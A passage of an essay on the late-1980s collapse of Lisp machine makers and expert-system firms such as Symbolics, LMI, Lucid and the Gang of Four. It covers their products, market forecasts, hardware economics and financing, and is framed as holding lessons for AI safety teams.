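# The collapse of Lisp machine firms and corporate AI groups in the late 1980s, and its lessons for AI safety teams

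## What the AI companies of the 1980s sold, and to whom

In the early 1980s, American computer scientists and investors founded companies to sell computers and software for artificial intelligence (AI), which until then had been almost wholly a university subject. Large corporations in other industries set up their own AI departments. Sales grew quickly until about 1986. Between then and 1993, most of the leading firms failed, shrank or changed business, and many of the corporate departments closed or merged into larger ones. The slump is one of the periods that people in the field call an "AI winter".

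AI companies now employ safety teams to find and reduce the dangers of their models. Like the AI groups of the 1980s, these teams depend on money from investors and sales, so the earlier collapse may hold a lesson for them. How much they can learn from it depends on whether the technology failed, the firms that sold it failed, or only the forecasts were wrong. Judging that requires some knowledge of what the firms sold and who bought it.

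### Expert systems, shells and Lisp

The main product of the boom was the expert system, a program that draws conclusions in a narrow field from rules and facts that human specialists have supplied. The best-known early example was MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s to help physicians choose antibiotics. Phillips (1999), in *If It Works, It's Not AI*, an MIT thesis on the AI firms of the period, reproduces one of MYCIN's rules. It appears third in the following chain, after two made-up and simplified rules in the same style:

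1. If the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, and the spinal fluid contains many white blood cells, then the infection is meningitis.
2. If the infection is meningitis, and the spinal fluid contains little sugar, then the infection may be bacterial.
3. If the infection is meningitis, and no organisms showed up in the stained culture, and the infection may be bacterial, and the patient has serious burns, then there is suggestive evidence that the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* is one of the causes.

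The program gets from a stiff neck to *Pseudomonas* by chaining three rules. The conclusion of rule 1 satisfies a condition of rule 2, and the two conclusions together satisfy half of rule 3's conditions. The laboratory result and the burns satisfy the rest. A program can chain forward from the facts or backward from a hypothesis. MYCIN worked backward, starting with a possible conclusion, searching for rules that would establish it, and asking the physician only for the facts those rules needed. The word "suggestive" stood for a number, which the program combined with others when several rules pointed to the same organism. The program could also list the rules it had used, which mattered for sales because users distrusted answers without reasons. According to Phillips, MYCIN's recommendations were about as accurate as a physician's.

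Knowledge engineers wrote the rules by interviewing specialists and putting the specialists' knowledge into a form the program could use. INPUT's *Information Services Markets Artificial Intelligence 1985-1990* (1985), a market forecast for software companies, lists a shortage of knowledge engineers as one of the three main obstacles to growth, along with high costs and customers' confusion about what AI was.

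A shell is software for building expert systems that the vendor sells without any knowledge in it, leaving the customer to supply the rules. Stanford researchers made one, EMYCIN, by removing the medical knowledge from MYCIN, which left a notation for rules and an inference engine, the program that chains them. A bank and a car maker could both buy the same shell, whereas a finished system for diagnosing meningitis has only one sort of buyer. INPUT expected shells to be the fastest-growing part of the market, at 63% a year, because almost every customer's problem would need its own set of rules.

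Programmers wrote most of the early expert systems in Lisp, a programming language from around 1960 that was the standard tool of American AI laboratories. A Lisp program has the same form as the data it works on, lists of symbols, so one program can easily build or alter another. This suited programmers who worked out what a program should do while writing it, a style that Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) call "exploratory programming" in *Expert Systems*. Lisp programs ran slowly on ordinary computers of the time because Lisp attaches to each piece of data a tag that records its type, and those computers handled the tags slowly. Engineers therefore developed the Lisp machine, a single-user computer with hardware and an operating system designed to run Lisp.

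### The sellers and their customers

Most of the founders came from MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, which all had AI laboratories. Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy started MIT's in 1959, and McCarthy started Stanford's in 1962. DARPA, the US defense research agency, paid for much of the work. Its support for AI declined in the late 1970s, and researchers began to look to industry. Japan gave them a sales argument in 1981 when it launched the Fifth Generation project, a joint effort of government, universities and companies to make AI practical by 1992. A 1983 book by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck presented the project to Americans as a threat. Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor, also co-founded two of the new software firms.

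Two makers of Lisp machines, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI), came out of the MIT laboratory in 1980 and used its design for their first computers. LMI sold about a dozen machines in its first year, at $100,000 each. Texas Instruments and Xerox, large companies with other income, also entered the market. Xerox's cheapest model cost $9,995 in 1985. By 1986 Lisp machine sales were about $200 million a year, of which Symbolics had 58%, LMI 13%, Texas Instruments 12% and Xerox 9%. The customers were research laboratories, military and aerospace organisations, and corporations that wanted to try AI. According to Phillips, many people bought Symbolics machines because of the publicity and had no idea what to do with them.

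The best-known sellers of expert-system software were four firms that the trade called the Gang of Four. Stanford researchers founded two of them, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, and four Carnegie Mellon scientists founded Carnegie Group. Inference, the oldest, started near Los Angeles without strong ties to any of the three big laboratories. Together the four firms had raised about $72 million by 1986. Each firm's main product was a shell. IntelliCorp charged about $60,000 for its shell, the Knowledge Engineering Environment (KEE). INPUT estimated up to $80,000 for the software and another $30,000 for the workstation to run it, a general-purpose single-user computer for technical work. Teknowledge sold a smaller shell for personal computers at $12,000.

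Lucid and Gold Hill sold versions of Lisp for ordinary computers, and Gold Hill also sold a shell, GoldWorks. Palladian and Applied Expert Systems sold finished expert systems with the knowledge already built in, mostly to the finance industry. Palladian's program for advising on capital spending, which drew on the expertise of MIT management professors, cost $95,000 in 1985.

Many of the buyers were in-house AI groups at companies whose main business was something else. The most famous in-house system was XCON, which the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used to configure customers' orders. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* reported 50 systems running at IBM and 200 at the chemical company Du Pont, whose AI director expected 2,000 by 1990. Financial firms adopted expert systems later. *Expert systems* (Johnson, Hewett and colleagues, 1988), an extract from a report by the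 research firm Ovum, reported expert systems in real use at 19 of the 29 banks contacted in the United States and Europe, all known for advanced work. A year earlier, many supposedly working systems had turned out on inspection to be trials.

*Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now* (1990), a trade newsletter from Cutter Information Corp., estimated that manufacturing accounted for 34% of expert-system use at the end of the decade, defense and other government agencies for 24%, finance for 18% and education for 8%. Corporate research and assorted industries made up the rest. The sample was small, and manufacturing included computer makers, who were among the most enthusiastic users of their own industry's products.

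In-house groups bought from the AI firms but also competed with them, because a company with its own AI staff could write its own systems. The US Commerce Department's *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry* put the North American market at roughly $600 million in 1993. Only about a third of that was AI vendors' sales and licence fees. Most of the rest was systems that companies and government agencies had developed for themselves.

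### How large the boom was

By the mid-1980s, AI conferences had become trade fairs. Gaines (2000), in *Knowledge Science and Technology*, recalls more than 7,500 people at the 1985 international AI conference, with crowds trying to get into halls that seated 500 or fewer. *The AAAI-86 Conference Exhibits* reports about 5,100 people and 110 exhibitors at the American conference a year later.

Revenue is much harder to establish, because most of the figures from the time are forecasts and each covers a different set of goods. The figures in the following table are in millions of dollars.

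| Estimate | 1983 | 1984 | 1985 | 1988 | 1989 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 projection in Gaines: software, computers, machine vision and speech | 208 | 443 | 719 | 2,380 | 3,225 | 4,245 |
| 1985 forecast by INPUT: software and services only | – | 65 | 115 | – | – | 885 |
| Later estimate by Cutter Information Corp.: US expert-system tool vendors, with their consulting | – | – | – | 88 | 105 | – |
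| Later figure in Phillips: whole industry | – | – | – | – | – | about 400 |

The two forecasts from 1985 are closer than they look. Computers make up half of the $719 million that Gaines reprints for that year, and machine vision makes up nearly another quarter. Expert systems, natural-language software and AI programming languages come to $154 million, compared with INPUT's $115 million. Gaines's totals exclude government contracts, which add a further $95 million in 1985. The sources disagree more about computers. The projection in Gaines gives $364 million for "AI computers" in 1985, while Phillips gives $85 million for all Lisp hardware at about that time. Other kinds of machine must account for some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

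Other forecasts were higher still. In 1986, predictions for the 1990 market ranged from $2 billion, in the magazine *Financial World*, to $12 billion, from the consulting firm Arthur D. Little. Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, notes that a market predicted to reach $4 billion turned out to be smaller by an order of magnitude, which fits the forecast of $4,245 million in Gaines and the market size of $400 million in Phillips. INPUT's narrower forecast was closer but still much too high. Adding the $20 million or more that conventional software houses earned from expert systems to Cutter's figure for 1989 gives about $125 million, a seventh of what INPUT forecast for 1990.

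These figures may be off by a factor of two or more. Phillips warns that reputable magazines printed very different figures for the same year. The editor of the Cutter newsletter admitted to a "less than scientific" method, which was to ask vendors and customers, add notes from old conversations, and adjust the results until they more or less agreed. Still, the newsletter's text gives $30 million for mid-priced tools in 1989, while its summary table gives $23.5 million. Ovum's figures were about twice as high, and the editor suspected that Ovum had ignored discounts and site licences.

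The errors in the forecasts were all on the optimistic side, probably partly because of the forecasters' sources and incentives. INPUT's researchers had interviewed the vendors. Stock analysts could have a more direct interest. In *Historical notes on artificial intelligence* (2015), a former analyst regrets having earned investment-banking fees by steering people into money-losing investments in Teknowledge, Symbolics and the Artificial Intelligence Corporation, a seller of natural-language software. Forecasters also stayed optimistic after the first bad results. Ovum's 1988 report described a "terrible period" in which all of the Gang of Four had lost money and cut staff, but still predicted growth of over 30% a year well into the 1990s. Early in 1990 the Cutter newsletter announced that the AI winter was over.

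The optimists were partly right about software sales. The *Critical Technology Assessment* reports that AI vendors' revenue in North America more than doubled between 1988 and 1993, to slightly over $200 million, which agrees fairly well with Cutter's $88 million as a starting point. But four large public vendors lost $106 million over those six years, on revenue of $473 million. Lisp machine sales collapsed, while customers spent more on AI software each year. The software firms that failed had mostly hired and raised capital for a market several times larger than the one they got.

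### Main events, 1980 to 1996

Phillips gives most of these dates.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1980 | MIT researchers found Symbolics and LMI. Stanford researchers found IntelliGenetics, later IntelliCorp. Inference has existed since 1979. |
| 1981 | About twenty Stanford researchers found Teknowledge. |
| 1983 | Carnegie Mellon scientists found Carnegie Group. IntelliGenetics goes public. |
| 1984 | Symbolics goes public. Texas Instruments brings out its Lisp machine, the Explorer. Palladian and Gold Hill open. |
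| 1986 | Teknowledge goes public. A group of LMI's staff leave and found Gensym, which sells expert systems for running factories. |
| 1987 | LMI files for bankruptcy. |
| 1988 | Xerox moves its AI unit into a new company, Envos. Around the end of the year Teknowledge merges with American Cimflex, a seller of manufacturing systems. |
| 1989 | Xerox shuts Envos. Palladian closes. |
| 1990 | Gold Hill, once 85 people, cuts its last 21 to ten; a few employees buy the firm and keep it going. |
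| 1991 | Texas Instruments drops the Explorer. A $34 million sale of IntelliCorp falls through, and the firm moves away from expert systems. |
| 1992 | Carnegie Group loses its defense business and lays off a fifth of its staff. |
| 1993 | Symbolics files for bankruptcy; a successor keeps its software alive. |
| 1994 | Lucid closes and sells its products piecemeal. |
| 1995 | Inference goes public as a maker of call-center software. Carnegie Group, by now mainly a custom software developer, goes public too. |
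| 1996 | Gensym goes public. |

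## How general-purpose workstations undercut the Lisp machine

Lisp machine sales collapsed in the late 1980s while customers were still spending more on AI software each year, so a general loss of interest in AI cannot fully explain the collapse. The usual explanation, which is mostly right, is that general-purpose workstations from Sun and others became good enough at running Lisp and cost much less. But price and speed do not explain everything, because the best Lisp machines were still faster than workstations when their sales fell, and the main firm selling Lisp for workstations also did badly.

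### Why ordinary computers ran Lisp slowly

A Fortran programmer declares the type of a variable, such as integer, so the compiler can translate an addition into a single machine instruction. In Lisp, a variable can hold an integer and later a list, so the computer has to check the values' types every time it adds. The trade magazine Computer Design (1986) gives the example of a program that tries to add a list to an integer. The computer can catch this mistake only while the program is running, by checking the type tags of the two values.

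An ordinary computer of 1980 had no separate place for the tags. A Lisp compiler had to pack them into spare bits of each word, then generate extra instructions to extract and compare the tags, strip them off before adding two numbers, and tag the result. Programmers could avoid some of this work by declaring types or switching off the checks, but then a mistake could produce a wrong answer without warning.

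Memory was the other problem. The standard computer in AI laboratories, DEC's PDP-10, used 18-bit addresses, so a program could reach only 2^18 words, or about a megabyte. It otherwise suited Lisp well. Gabriel points out in *AI: Winter of Our Discontent* (2024) that two addresses fitted into one word, so a single word could store one link of a Lisp list. DEC's newer VAX had a far larger address space, but big Lisp programs were slowed considerably by moving data between memory and disk.

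Researchers also had to share these computers. Weinreb, a co-founder of Symbolics, remembers in *Rebuttal to Stallman's Story About The Formation of Symbolics and LMI* that fifteen people at the MIT laboratory used one machine with a one-megahertz processor. The MIT designers wanted to give each programmer a whole computer. Bawden, Greenblatt and colleagues (1977) argued in *LISP Machine Progress Report* that this would cost less than it seemed, because a small personal disk could deliver data about as fast as the large disk of a shared system.

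### What the special hardware did

*Symbolics Architecture* (Moon, 1987) describes the hardware of the Symbolics 3600 family, the leading Lisp machines of the mid-1980s. Each 36-bit word of memory could hold a 32-bit number with a 2-bit tag, or a 28-bit address with a 6-bit tag, and the remaining two bits helped to store lists compactly. To add two values, the processor treated them as integers while a separate circuit checked their tags. If both were integers, the sum was ready after one clock cycle. If not, the processor ignored the sum and switched to a routine that handled other kinds of number or reported an error. The check therefore took no extra time, but the tags added about 10% to the main memory and 11% to the disk.

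The routine for the unusual cases was microcode, a set of small programs inside the processor that carry out complicated instructions. Other computers had microcode, but Symbolics wrote its own for Lisp operations such as searching a list or calling a function. Lisp programs consist largely of functions that call one another, and when calls are slow, programmers are tempted to write long, tangled functions instead. The 3600 kept data from the most recent calls in a fast memory of 1,024 words, so a simple call and return took fewer than 20 clock cycles.

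Lisp also spares programmers from managing memory, because a garbage collector finds data that a program no longer uses and frees the space. Tags make this safer by showing which words in memory are addresses and which are only numbers. However, searching all of a large memory takes a long time. Moon's *Garbage Collection in a Large Lisp System* (1984) describes a hardware-assisted collector that treats short-lived, "ephemeral" data separately. Most data become useless soon after a program creates them, so searching the newest data recovers most of the space. The first 3600s came without a working collector. Their users ran programs until the memory filled up, which could take days, then saved everything to disk and started again. Programmers later adapted the ephemeral method to ordinary computers, so Lisp machines lost this advantage.

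The 3600's 28-bit addresses gave a program 1,024 times as many words as the PDP-10, but by Moon's count the VAX could address as many usable words as the 3600.

The Lisp machine's speed advantage depended on the test and the competing system. Moon compared a Symbolics 3640 with a VAX and a Motorola 68020, a standard workstation chip, all taking about the same time per basic step. On a Fortran test, the VAX was 1.8 times as fast as the Symbolics. On a Lisp test, the Symbolics was 3.9 times as fast as the VAX running DEC's Lisp, 1.75 times as fast as the VAX running a different Lisp, and 2.1 times as fast as the 68020. The Symbolics was also checking for errors throughout, while error checks were switched off on the other systems.

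These results are less favourable to special hardware than they look. Two versions of Lisp on the same VAX differed in speed by a factor of 2.2, so better software could add about as much speed as the special processor did. Moon had also scaled a 68020 result from 16 megahertz down to 10 to equalise the time per step. At 16 megahertz, the Symbolics lead on this test shrinks from a factor of 2.1 to about 1.3. The 3640 was not the fastest Symbolics model, and Moon warns against taking the numbers very seriously. Still, a lead of this size could not support a much higher price for long.

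### How long a head start lasts

Suppose that a Lisp machine starts out k times better than a workstation in price-performance, meaning speed on Lisp programs per dollar. Its price-performance doubles every Ts years, and the workstation's doubles every Tg years. After t years the Lisp machine has reached k × 2^(t/Ts) and the workstation 2^(t/Tg). Setting these equal and taking logarithms gives the length of the lead in years:

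t = log2(k) / (1/Tg − 1/Ts)

With the illustrative values k = 4, Tg = 2 and Ts = 4, the lead lasts 2 / (1/2 − 1/4) = 8 years.

| Year | Lisp machine | Workstation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 5.7 | 2 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 6 | 11.3 | 8 |
| 8 | 16 | 16 |

A better design extends the lead by a fixed amount of time. Starting with k = 8 instead of 4 adds only four years. The growth rates matter more. If workstations double every 1.5 years instead of every two, the original lead lasts 4.8 years.

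If both kinds of machine improve at the same rate, the Lisp machine never loses its lead. Moon in effect assumed this when he expected conventional processors to stay "a couple of years ahead" in speed and cost because they sold in larger numbers. With Tg = 2, a constant two-year lag puts the Lisp machine behind by a factor of two, so a design that is four times better stays ahead indefinitely. Moon also noted that the processor usually made up less than a quarter of a system's cost, and that disks and power supplies cost the same in either kind of machine.

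The argument fails if the lag grew, and it probably did. Workstation makers could buy ever faster and cheaper chips from Intel and Motorola, and Weinreb says Symbolics found it hard to keep up. Phillips adds that makers of specialized chips usually have much smaller research budgets than their general-purpose rivals. They also have fewer customers to spread the cost of a new design over, and a comparison of parts leaves out that disadvantage.

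The real growth rates of price-performance are uncertain. Phillips reports that the price of a Symbolics machine fell from $140,000 to $40,000 in the six years to 1987. If the machines' speed had not changed, their price-performance would have doubled every 3.3 years. They did get faster, so the true doubling time may be shorter, but part of the price drop was probably discounting under pressure from competitors.

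### Lisp on workstations

Good Lisp for ordinary computers came partly from former Symbolics programmers. According to Phillips, Symbolics laid off a group working on a Lisp for mainstream hardware in 1983 to save money. They joined Richard Gabriel, a Lisp specialist at Stanford, and a manager from IntelliCorp to found Lucid, which Gabriel dates to 1984.

The Common Lisp standard helped workstations compete. Lisp had split into several dialects, and a program written for one often did not run on another. DARPA wanted to fund only one dialect, so Gabriel and others negotiated Common Lisp as a compromise. Customers could then move a program from a Lisp machine to a workstation with much less rewriting, although programs that relied on Symbolics' own tools remained tied to its machines. By 1987, Gabriel says, several good companies sold competent versions of Lisp. His own was one of them, but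 Weinreb, who was on the Lisp machine side, agrees that Lisp on conventional hardware had become good enough for most purposes. Part of the reason is that handling tags in software can take fairly little processing time if the compiler does it well.

Lucid sold mainly to computer makers, including Sun, Hewlett-Packard and IBM, which passed its Lisp on to their own customers, sparing Lucid the cost of a large sales force. Its annual revenue never exceeded $5 million, on $15 million of venture capital, though it should have prospered if Lisp users had simply moved from Lisp machines to workstations. The computer makers lost interest when they saw that the Lisp market was not growing enough, so Lucid had to start selling directly.

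In 1992 Lucid released Energize, a set of programming tools for C and C++. It sold reasonably well but was hard to install and took a long time to learn. Then a Japanese distributor held back a payment, Lucid's bank became nervous about an overdue $450,000 credit line, and the investors refused to put in more money. When Lucid closed in 1994, ordinary creditors got about twenty cents on the dollar. Lucid failed even though its technology worked and ran on the general-purpose workstations that displaced Lisp machines. This suggests that falling demand for Lisp was a separate cause of the Lisp machine's decline, and Weinreb largely agrees.

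Workstations also ran Unix, an operating system that many makers shared, so the same programs were available on machines from several companies. A buyer could use a Sun workstation for Lisp and for other work. The formula leaves out these benefits. If they made a workstation worth twice as much to the buyer, the Lisp machine's initial advantage in the example would fall from 4 to 2, and its lead from eight years to four.

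### What the machines cost and who sold them

Prices from the period are confusing because many sources don't name the model. Horton (1988), in *Re: Symbolics stock*, reprints a news article by Glenn Zorpette that names the models. The 1988 prices and the Explorer's price in this table come from that article, and the others come from Phillips.

| Machine | Price | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolics, model not named | $140,000, falling to $40,000 | six years to 1987 |
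| Symbolics, model not named | $25,000–30,000 | mid-1980s |
| Sun "6800" | about half the previous figure | mid-1980s |
| Symbolics 3650 | over $50,000 | 1988 |
| TI Explorer | $40,000 | introduced 1984 |
| TI Explorer II | over $50,000 | 1988 |
| TI microExplorer | $15,000–25,000 | 1988 |
| Xerox 1185 | $9,995 | 1985 |
| Xerox 1186 | $15,865 | 1985 |

Tom Knight, another co-founder of Symbolics, recalled the figure of $25,000 to $30,000 more than ten years later. It is hard to reconcile with the other Symbolics prices unless he meant a small model. The "6800" was probably a Sun with a processor from Motorola's 68000 series.

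Going by their market shares, Symbolics sold about $116 million worth of Lisp machines in 1986, LMI $26 million, Texas Instruments $24 million and Xerox $18 million. A few large orders could decide a company's position. In 1985, the computer maker Sperry agreed to buy $42 million worth of Explorers from Texas Instruments over three years, an average of $14 million a year, which was more than half of Texas Instruments' 1986 Lisp machine sales. Texas Instruments also sold 400 machines to MIT's computer science laboratory at prices that Symbolics and LMI could not match. As a larger company, it could afford to lose money on Lisp machines, so Symbolics and LMI faced price pressure from another Lisp machine maker as well as from Sun.

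### Lisp chips for the Macintosh

Zorpette reports that by the spring of 1988, sales of Texas Instruments' and Xerox's Lisp machines had been slow for months. Texas Instruments and Symbolics responded by putting their special Lisp processors on a single chip and selling it on a board that plugged into an ordinary computer. Customers would get fast Lisp and could still run other companies' software.

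In March 1988, Texas Instruments announced the microExplorer, an Apple Macintosh II with a Lisp chip. People who already owned a Macintosh II could buy the upgrade for $10,000. The microExplorer was about two and a half times as fast as the original Explorer, and Zorpette found that it ran Lisp better than general-purpose workstations of similar price. If the Explorer cost $40,000 when it came out in 1984, price-performance had risen four- to nearly sevenfold in four years, doubling every 1.5 to 2 years, about as fast as ordinary chips were improving. The company could move to a single chip only once, but special hardware still had a technical lead in 1988, when customers had already started to leave.

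Symbolics released its own board, the MacIvory, later in 1988, and a version for Sun workstations the next year. It planned to serve three groups: researchers who needed a full $50,000 Lisp machine, people who wanted a Lisp processor inside a personal computer or workstation, and people with modest needs that software alone could meet. The first group was the company's original market, and Symbolics conceded much of the rest to ordinary computers. Weinreb thinks the boards came too late and that Symbolics picked the wrong partners, since the Macintosh did not become the leading platform.

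Texas Instruments had other businesses to fall back on. Its AI and industrial automation activities lost money in 1987, which the news service Tech Monitor attributes partly to the bankruptcy of a major customer, presumably LMI. The company dropped the Explorer early in 1991, and its marketing manager said that the industry as a whole had not taken to Lisp hardware.

Xerox had tried the low end of the market. In 1985 it agreed to sell 1,000 Model 1186 Lisp machines for $20 million to Applied Expert Systems, which wanted to resell them to financial planners with its planning program installed. The deal was larger than all of Xerox's Lisp machine sales in 1986. But most financial planners did not use computers, and customers balked at installing special hardware for one program. Xerox turned its AI unit into a company called Envos, which kept selling the 1186 until Xerox closed it in 1989 and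 took the products back.

### Were the machines worth the extra money?

Symbolics engineers did not accept that a workstation running Lisp was an equal substitute. Moon argued that the Lisp machine was better for developing software because programmers could change a program while it was running, the hardware caught their mistakes, and they never had to give up those checks to gain speed. He thought this mattered most for large, ambitious programs, which are rarely free of errors when customers get them. Knight told Phillips that the Symbolics was far more productive than a Sun, though it cost twice as much. Weinreb, who later worked on an airline reservation system with a core written in Common Lisp, still wished for a Lisp machine.

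All three helped to build the machines, and none measured productivity in support of the claim. But the claim could be true even if the gain in productivity was modest. Suppose a programmer costs $60,000 a year and keeps a computer for three years. At Knight's prices, the Symbolics costs at most $15,000 more than the Sun, so it pays for itself if the programmer becomes about 8% more productive. Even a $50,000 machine against a $15,000 workstation needs a gain of only about 19%. A gain of that size is quite plausible for an experienced Lisp programmer on a difficult project. A beginner would first have to learn the system, and Zorpette quotes a consultant who said that suppliers had vastly underrated the training required.

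The argument fails for people who only run finished programs. A financial planner gains nothing from being able to alter software while it runs, and the extra cost recurs for every user. Weinreb says Symbolics did very well with software developers but knew it had to reach people who only used the software to really succeed. He names only one company that built a product exclusively for Symbolics machines, the maker of a computer-aided design system called ICAD. Palladian also started on Symbolics machines, but in March 1987 it moved its financial program to an Apollo workstation to lower the price. By then, according to Phillips, nearly everyone who wanted a Lisp machine already had one.

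## How Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. ran out of money

Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI) went bankrupt in 1987 and Symbolics in 1993, although a firm in a shrinking market can also cut its size, merge or sell something else. Both had started with the same MIT design, but LMI's founder wanted to pay for growth out of sales, while Symbolics took investors' money from the start. Comparing the two firms gives some idea of how much their financing and management mattered, as opposed to the product.

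### The split over outside capital

Richard Greenblatt, one of the designers of the MIT Lisp machine, proposed starting a company with the others on the project. According to Weinreb, who joined Symbolics, Greenblatt wanted to take no outside investment and to be chief executive himself. Weinreb thinks a company that had to manufacture hardware had no hope without outside investment, and says the others very much doubted that Greenblatt could run a business. Because of these disagreements, they set up two companies instead of one.

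Stallman (1983), in *The Road to GNU*, describes the same events as a betrayal. He was a programmer at the laboratory who joined neither company and later founded the free-software movement. In his version, Greenblatt planned a company that would grow slowly and avoid most outside investment, because investors would insist on conventional methods. When colleagues objected to Greenblatt's lack of business experience, he brought in Russell Noftsker, a former administrator of the laboratory. Noftsker and the others then dropped Greenblatt and founded Symbolics, in what Stallman calls a "most businesslike stab in the back".

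In both accounts, Greenblatt rejects all or most outside money and his colleagues doubt him as a manager. The accounts differ on motives and on how the split affected the laboratory. Stallman says Symbolics hired everyone at MIT who was "not welded down". Weinreb counts four full-time recruits from the AI laboratory and one part-time, while Phillips gives fourteen. Weinreb's count is probably the best, since he lists the founders by name and previous employer. But losing even five people could cripple a small group of system programmers, so Stallman may be right about the damage.

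### LMI takes money late

LMI had sold only 23 machines by the end of 1983, according to Phillips, and its staff built each one by hand. Symbolics had more cash and was pulling ahead. Greenblatt found outside investment distasteful, but LMI needed it, and in 1983 Texas Instruments bought 25% of the company. Venture capital firms also invested.

The same year, LMI brought out the Lambda, which combined a Lisp processor with a Motorola processor running Unix. Customers could run Lisp and ordinary software on one computer, about five years before Texas Instruments and Symbolics offered something similar on the Macintosh. But LMI had trouble manufacturing its machines. By the end of 1984 Texas Instruments, which owned a quarter of LMI, had lost patience and decided to make competing machines under a licence that LMI was in no position to refuse.

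Texas Instruments was probably also LMI's supplier. Tech Monitor's *Texas Instruments 1987 net sales declined moderately* reports that the bankruptcy of a customer that had used Texas Instruments as a contract manufacturer added to the company's 1987 loss. The customer was presumably LMI.

By 1985, LMI had 170 employees and had not made a profit since 1980. A new chief executive, Ward MacKenzie from DEC, raised another $18.1 million by November, bringing total investment to $40 million. The company's sales in 1984 had been $10 million. LMI moved most of its staff to cheaper offices outside Boston. In the summer of 1986, the team behind its factory-control software left to found Gensym. LMI filed for bankruptcy on April 1, 1987. If the last round of investment had run out by then, LMI had been spending over a million dollars a month more than it took in.

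GigaMos, a company owned by the Montreal businessman Guy Montpetit, bought LMI's assets for $3.25 million. Tech Monitor reports that Symbolics and the computer maker Data General had made lower bids, and that the price included money customers still owed LMI. In a draft letter, GigaMos promised owners of Lambdas the same service as before.

GigaMos soon failed too, but the sources disagree about why. Phillips says that a Japanese firm sued it over an unrelated matter and that the lawsuit put it out of business. Seagraves (2017) had heard that GigaMos could not pay its staff and went into receivership, and that former employees took much of the equipment instead of money. Seagraves wrote this in *LMI Lambda?*, a post on a mailing list for owners of old computers, in reply to a member who believed that the authorities had seized the assets in the GigaText affair, a scandal over a translation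 company backed by the Canadian province of Saskatchewan. These could all be parts of one collapse, because a lawsuit against the owner could have cut off the money for wages. Phillips is the better source, because the posts are second-hand and were written about thirty years later, but she covers the failure in only a couple of sentences.

### Symbolics grows on investors' money

Symbolics began with $250,000 from friends and relatives, then raised $1.5 million from venture capital firms and, early in 1982, $500,000 from an electronics company. It still nearly ran out of money that year. Its new machine, the 3600, was due to ship in July but was still not ready in November, and investors would not pay for more development until they saw one working. Phillips says an employee lent the company enough cash to carry on, while a teenage programmer got three machines running and received a Porsche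 as a reward. The investors then provided $2.6 million.

Another crisis followed in 1984, when Symbolics had 300 employees. The investors thought Noftsker was spending too much, and he stepped down as chief executive in April. John Kulp, who took over operations, started selling the next model before it was ready, so customers stopped ordering the current one. The board brought Noftsker back. He shipped the new machines before they worked so that the sales would appear in the accounts, and had engineers fix them afterwards. Symbolics sold shares to the public that November. It learned that its head of sales and marketing was bankrupt only when it sent out the prospectus.

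So Symbolics had serious management problems well before its market declined, but growth hid them. In May 1986, Symbolics (1986) reported that its latest quarterly revenue was $30.8 million, up 71% on the year before. It had 800 employees and had installed more than 2,000 machines. These figures appeared in an announcement that it was sponsoring a motor-racing team by providing a computer.

*Symbolics, Inc*, an MIT student paper by Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues, is based partly on interviews with former staff. It describes lavish offices, company cars and salaries above the industry norm. It compares the company to a lottery winner, and Weinreb agrees completely.

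The largest known commitment was Symbolics' ten-year lease on a building near Los Angeles. The Los Angeles Times' *Chatsworth Firm Signs Lease for $23 Million* (1986) reported in January that the company had leased 228,000 square feet, more than half of it for manufacturing, to replace 95,000. The new space was 2.4 times as large, while the company expected its staff there to grow by 28% within a year, from 235 to 300.

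The lease was less reckless than it looks, because if sales had kept growing at 71% a year, Symbolics would have needed 2.4 times its output in about 20 months. But growth stopped before the end of the year, when the lease still had almost a decade to run. Symbolics also signed a ten-year lease in Burlington, Massachusetts, in 1986. Graylin and colleagues quote the company's assistant general counsel, who did not think anyone had asked whether there would be a broader market once Symbolics had saturated the existing one.

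### What Symbolics could and could not cut

Symbolics' fiscal years ended around the end of June, so fiscal 1987 began in mid-1986. The figures below are in millions of dollars. They come from Graylin and colleagues, except for the 1985 revenue, which comes from the press kit, and the 1987 loss, which comes from the news article that Horton reprints.

| Fiscal year | Products | Services | Total revenue | Result |
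|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | – | – | 69 | – |
| 1986 | 101.6 | 12.6 | 114.2 | – |
| 1987 | 82.1 | 21.6 | 103.7 | loss of over 25 |
| 1988 | 55.6 | 25.5 | 81.1 | loss |

Product sales fell by $46 million in two years. Services such as training and consulting grew, but they replaced only $13 million of that.

Most of Symbolics' loss in fiscal 1987 came in the first quarter, when it lost $18.1 million, including one-off charges. Tech Monitor reported that it laid off 160 people, or 17% of its workforce, in the second quarter. That means it must have had about 940 employees before the layoffs, 140 more than in May 1986, so it was still hiring when the market began to decline. By January 1988 it had about 730 employees, and Tech Monitor reported that it would cut another 10%. A later chief executive reduced the workforce to 450, less than half its peak.

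Symbolics cut staff first because the savings were large and came quickly. If an employee cost $60,000 a year, as in the earlier example of the programmer, cutting 73 people in January 1988 saved about $4.4 million a year. Rent on the Los Angeles building averaged $2.3 million a year, so getting rid of the whole building would have saved only about half as much. Weinreb says there was a glut of office space, and the company could not find tenants to take over its leases. Buying out the Los Angeles lease would also have been hard, because about $20 million of rent remained, assuming even payments, and Symbolics had $12.1 million in cash.

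In the year to January 1988, the workforce shrank by about 22%, but operating expenses fell by only about 16%. Severance pay from the layoffs could account for some of the difference, but rent and other fixed costs probably do too. Those fixed costs became a larger share of expenses with every round of cuts.

The January 1988 announcement also included a charge for "excess capacity and assets", which presumably covered space the company no longer needed. Symbolics warned that the charges would substantially increase its loss for the quarter. Yet the article in Horton gives a loss of only $2.7 million for that quarter, down from $4.5 million the quarter before. The $2.7 million may exclude the charges.

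Symbolics could have stopped spending on new chips at any time, but then it would have had nothing to sell once its 3600 family was out of date. In 1987 it spent twice the industry average on research and development. It kept developing Ivory, a single-chip version of its Lisp processor, through the layoffs. When Symbolics announced the chip, it promised three times the speed of existing models, but Tech Monitor noted that products using it would not arrive until the second half of the next year.

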